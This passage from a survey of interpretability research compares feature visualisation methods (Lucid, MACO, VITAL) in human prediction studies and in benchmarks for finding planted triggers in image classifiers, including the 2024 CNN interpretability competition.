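Photographs also remained more helpful than generated images. The researchers adjusted the number of steps and the diversity penalty for each model, so Lucid's usual settings were not the only cause. Generated images were substantially more useful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, though still less useful than photographs. The difference between the two models fits the suspected link between adversarial examples and noise in visualisations. The study provides less evidence about generated images for vision transformers, because the researchers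 knew of no generally accepted way to produce such images.

The most important result is that accuracy on a slightly harder test fell sharply when the examples were photographs and almost to chance when they were generated images. The original test photographs were the ones that activated a unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the models, the researchers instead took test photographs from less extreme parts of the range, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level still activates the unit more than 99% of ImageNet does, but about 13,000 photographs activate it more.

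The units' activations tapered off smoothly, so the harder photographs did not seem to involve a separate kind of response. People had apparently learned what a unit's strongest responses looked like but little about the rest of its behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues proved that the strongest responses cannot guarantee an understanding of the rest, and here the problem appears with real units and photographs.

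Studies with human participants are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. More detailed predictions take longer. When Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to score the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature in each patch of an image, two features took 25 minutes on average. Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with an automatic measure of visual similarity. They used only photographs, because generated images had consistently scored lower in tests with people.

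### Whether MACO improves prediction

MACO and VITAL both make generated images look more natural, and each method's developers tested it on people. The MACO paper, *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, reports a version of the task with covered photographs. The researchers recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Each participant saw images made with Lucid's Fourier method, MACO images with or without the transparency map, or no generated images. The units were the logits for 19 classes in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

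MACO helped, whereas the Fourier method did not differ significantly from showing no images. Compared with no images, MACO raised the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by 0.92 without the transparency map and by 0.69 with it. The reported contrasts imply a rise of about 0.26 for the Fourier method. If people with no images were right 60% of the time, these rises would correspond to accuracies of about 79%, 75% and 66%.

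In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time, because one of the two squares often covered only background and the answer was obvious. The researchers then moved that square to another object or to a different part of the same object. Without the no-image condition, 83% accuracy could easily have been mistaken for evidence that a visualisation method worked.

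All the units in this study were class logits, so people could do the task partly by recognising the class. Someone who recognises broccoli in the generated images can choose the photograph with more visible broccoli without learning anything unexpected about the network. It is harder to say how much MACO would help with a hidden unit that has no familiar name.

The vision transformer was the hardest network to predict. The odds of a right answer were about 1.6 times as high for ResNet50 and 1.4 times as high for VGG16. This does not show that the transformer's visualisations were worse, because the comparison includes people who saw none and the statistical model assumed that each kind of image helped equally with all three networks. The transformer may instead respond to parts of a photograph that people would not expect.

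### Recognition in the VITAL studies

*VITAL* reports a study with 58 participants and three tasks:

- rating how well a generated image matches a class name, from 1 to 5
- rating how well the image for a hidden unit matches real images that activate it strongly
- describing a class image in their own words, without seeing the class name

VITAL did best on all three tasks, but they measure recognition rather than prediction, since participants did not have to predict what the network would do. The second task also favours VITAL, because its images for hidden units are made to imitate the activations of strongly activating image patches, and participants judged how closely the results resembled such images.

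The third task is the most convincing because participants had no label to guide them. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar each description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than MACO's or DeepInversion's. People could therefore see what VITAL's images depicted. However, VITAL builds those images from photographs of the class, so this result is weak evidence of what the class logit depends on.

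A smaller study with 42 people comes closer to measuring prediction, since it followed the protocol of the MACO study. For hidden units, participants chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. For class logits, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100%, against 93% for MACO and 90% for the Fourier method. The last two percentages match 39 and 38 correct answers out of 42, so they probably differ by a single answer. The study reports no score for people without images, which the MACO pilot shows can be high.

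The studies also differ in what they compared:

| Study | Participants | Type of task | Photographs as an alternative | Condition without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | 10 and 23 | Prediction | Yes | Yes |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | 323 | Prediction | Yes | Yes |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Over 1,900 | Prediction | Yes | No |
| MACO | 174 | Prediction | No | Yes |
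| VITAL, main study | 58 | Recognition | No | No |
| VITAL, smaller study | 42 | Prediction | No | No |

Neither MACO nor VITAL has been tested in the comparison with real images that the older method lost. This matters most for VITAL, because anyone who can run it on a hidden unit already has the 50 real patches it starts from and could look at those instead.

### Planted triggers and attribution

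Testing whether a tool finds faults is hard because nobody has a complete list of a network's faults. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by studying image classifiers with 12 planted faults. Each fault links a trigger to a wrong class, and the researchers know both in advance.

Four of the triggers are small patches, such as a smiley face that makes the network label an image "bullfrog". Four are visual styles, such as jaguar fur, applied to the whole image. The other four are ordinary objects, such as a fork, which can make the network label a photograph "cicada". The object triggers are the most realistic but the least reliable, changing the label in 31% to 43% of cases.

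The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods from Captum on the patch triggers, using a ResNet50 and a VGG19. Every test image contained the trigger, which made the task much easier because a good heatmap only had to highlight it. They scored each method by the correlation between its heatmap and a mask that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and used a simple edge detector as the baseline.

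Most of the methods struggled to beat the edge detector, and only occlusion did so consistently. Plain gradients, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley sampling were slightly better on average. The paper does not list integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP among the better methods. An engineer who relied on one of these heatmaps could have missed a visible fault.

The score is somewhat harsh, however. The patch is 64 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, or about 8% of the area. If the network recognised the smiley face by its eyes and mouth, which fill a quarter of the patch, a heatmap highlighting exactly those pixels would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the full mask. The square mask may also have favoured occlusion, which produces blocky heatmaps because it slides a rectangle over the image. But the edge detector is scored against the same mask, so these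 problems do not excuse a method that fails to beat it.

### Generating the trigger

Generating an image requires no photograph of the trigger, which helps when nobody knows what to look for. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing generation methods and two new ones. Four of the existing methods used Lucent to visualise either the logit of the affected class or ten neurons in the layer before it, representing the image with either Fourier coefficients or a CPPN.

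For each trigger, people saw ten images from one method and chose from eight possible triggers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The study had 1,000 participants, with 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the images from all of them. With 100 answers, the standard error of a success rate is at most five percentage points.

No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time. The best reached 49%, according to Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. If participants either knew the answer or guessed among the eight options, they knew it about 42% of the time. Results for Lucent depended heavily on how it was used:

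| What Lucent visualised | With a CPPN | With Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| The class logit | Among the four best of the nine methods | No convincing success |
| Ten neurons in the layer before | Worse than the logit | No convincing success |

The columns differ strikingly even though the network and the logit are the same. CPPN images are a poor guide to texture, but they were much more useful for this task. A user who tried only Lucent's Fourier setting could have wrongly concluded that there was nothing to find.

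Visualising hidden neurons may have failed partly because of how the researchers chose them. They ran ordinary validation images through the network, doubled each neuron's activation in turn, and kept the ten neurons that raised the class logit most. Doubling an activation *a* with weight *w* raises the logit by *wa*. For example, a neuron for insect wings with a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 2 would raise the logit by 1. A neuron for forks with a weight of 3 would raise it by only 0.3 if its average activation were 0.1 because few of the images contain a fork. The wing neuron would rank higher even though the fork neuron has six times the weight.

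Casper and colleagues offer other explanations. A trigger may activate a pattern across many neurons, and images of single neurons can show features that have little to do with the fault. Some runs also produced plain grey images because the optimiser failed with Lucent's off-the-shelf code, so the score partly reflects the software.

The three best methods came from research on adversarial examples. Two of them use an image generator to draw patches that push a network towards a chosen class. The third, SNAFUE, takes such patches and searches a large collection of real images for ones that produce similar activations. People scored highest when they saw the images from all nine methods, but not by a significant margin. No method worked for the style triggers.

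Choosing a trigger from a list of eight options is also easier than finding a real fault without a list. The researchers suspect that people sometimes chose the right trigger from images that were essentially noise, because the noise happened to resemble it more than the alternatives. Planted triggers also tend to create unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

### The 2024 competition

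The competition in 2024 used the same network and invited new methods. Entrants had to beat the 49% record and to name four secret triggers, all of them ordinary objects, by any means they liked. One entry, a refined version of the patch generator, set a new record. Naming the secret triggers is closer to real fault-finding because there was no list of options:

| Entry | Secret triggers named, out of four |
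|---|---|
| Refined patch generator (RFLA-Gen2) | 4 |
| TextCAVs | 4 |
| FEUD | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | 3 |
| SNAFUE | 1 |

Prototype Generation is the closest of these to Lucid. It optimises the pixels directly, with random transformations and a reward for diversity. Its developers found that maximising the class logit tended to hide the trigger behind the ordinary features of the class, so they used a cosine similarity instead. Anyone who visualises a class to look for faults faces the same problem. The image for "cicada", for example, will mostly show cicadas, because the network has also learned their ordinary features well.

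TextCAVs tests concepts instead of generating images. It adapts TCAV so that a user can type a concept's name, which CLIP turns into a direction in the network. To find the triggers, it compared the suspect network with a normal ImageNet classifier and listed the concepts that affected only the suspect one. RFLA-Gen2 also used a normal network, so both entries that named all four triggers had a clean model for comparison. Someone investigating an ordinary fault may not have one.

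Casper and colleagues conclude that at least some methods can now reveal every patch and object trigger in the benchmark. No method could yet reveal the style triggers. This may be due to a weakness of the methods, or people may find it hard to recognise a style from examples.

### Faults that nobody planted

People have used these tools to find faults that nobody had planted, but few cases are documented. Casper and colleagues credit Shan Carter and colleagues (2019) with finding three with the help of feature visualisation. In each, pasting a real object into a photograph of one ImageNet class made a classifier choose another class. To find these faults, people had to interpret the visualisations, guess which object might cause a mistake, and try it.

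SNAFUE automates most of that process. It reproduced all nine known faults of this kind, including those three, and found many others in a ResNet-18. Adding a cat to an image could make the network mistake an envelope for a carton, and adding a young child could make it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. The researchers attribute these two faults to biases in the training photographs. Other faults were stranger. For example, red and orange cars made the network more likely to answer "fiddler crab".

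The researchers pasted each image into 50 photographs and measured how often the network's answer changed, which makes these findings more convincing than a suspicious-looking picture. Most of the faults involved classes that the network already confused. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 real images worked on at least half of the photographs.

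Other faults are only suspected. *VITAL* reports that the "pineapple" class depends on neurons whose images show groups of fruit, and calls this a sign of overfitting. Many of the training photographs do show pineapples with other fruit. But the paper does not report removing the other fruit to see whether the prediction changed, so the claim of overfitting remains a guess.

For attribution, Casper and colleagues mention earlier successes only in language models, where researchers used the scores to guide small changes to a text until the model made a mistake. Attribution can also help explain a mistake someone has already noticed, as CRAFT did when a model labelled an astronaut "shovel". Finding an unknown fault is harder, because the user needs an input that triggers the fault before attribution can help explain it.

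### Why success at one task need not carry over

Lucid's Fourier images did not significantly help people predict a model in the MACO study, and they did not reveal the planted triggers in the fault-finding studies. Staying close to real images seemed to help with both prediction and fault-finding. Photographs were the best examples in the task with two photographs, and the better methods for finding triggers used real images or a generator trained on them. Results varied so much between units and between triggers that a few good examples are little evidence of how well a method works.

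Predicting a model and finding its faults depend on different knowledge. Suppose 1,000 photographs strongly activate the "cicada" logit, of which 990 show cicadas and ten show forks. In a task with two options, someone who knows only about the cicadas can recognise 990 of the photographs and guess the other ten, scoring 99.5% on average without having learned anything about the fault. Someone who knows only about the forks has found the fault but would score 50.5% on average.

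The same example shows why photographs can be best for prediction but poor for finding faults. If a user looks at nine of the 1,000 photographs at random, there is a 91% chance that none contains a fork. If the dataset has no photographs with forks, looking at more of it will not help. A generated image can still show a fork, although cicadas may fill the image instead.

Finding a fault is also not the same as fixing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a separate measure for each use:

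explanation utility = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without)

debugging utility = P(error fixed with explanation) − P(error fixed without)

In the 2021 study with covered photographs, generated images had an explanation utility of about eight percentage points, and the other kinds of example had six or seven. None of the studies above measured debugging utility. Participants in the trigger benchmark identified faults but did not repair them, and no group worked without images. To measure debugging utility, researchers would have to give two teams the same faulty network, let only one use the tools, and count how many faults each team fixed.
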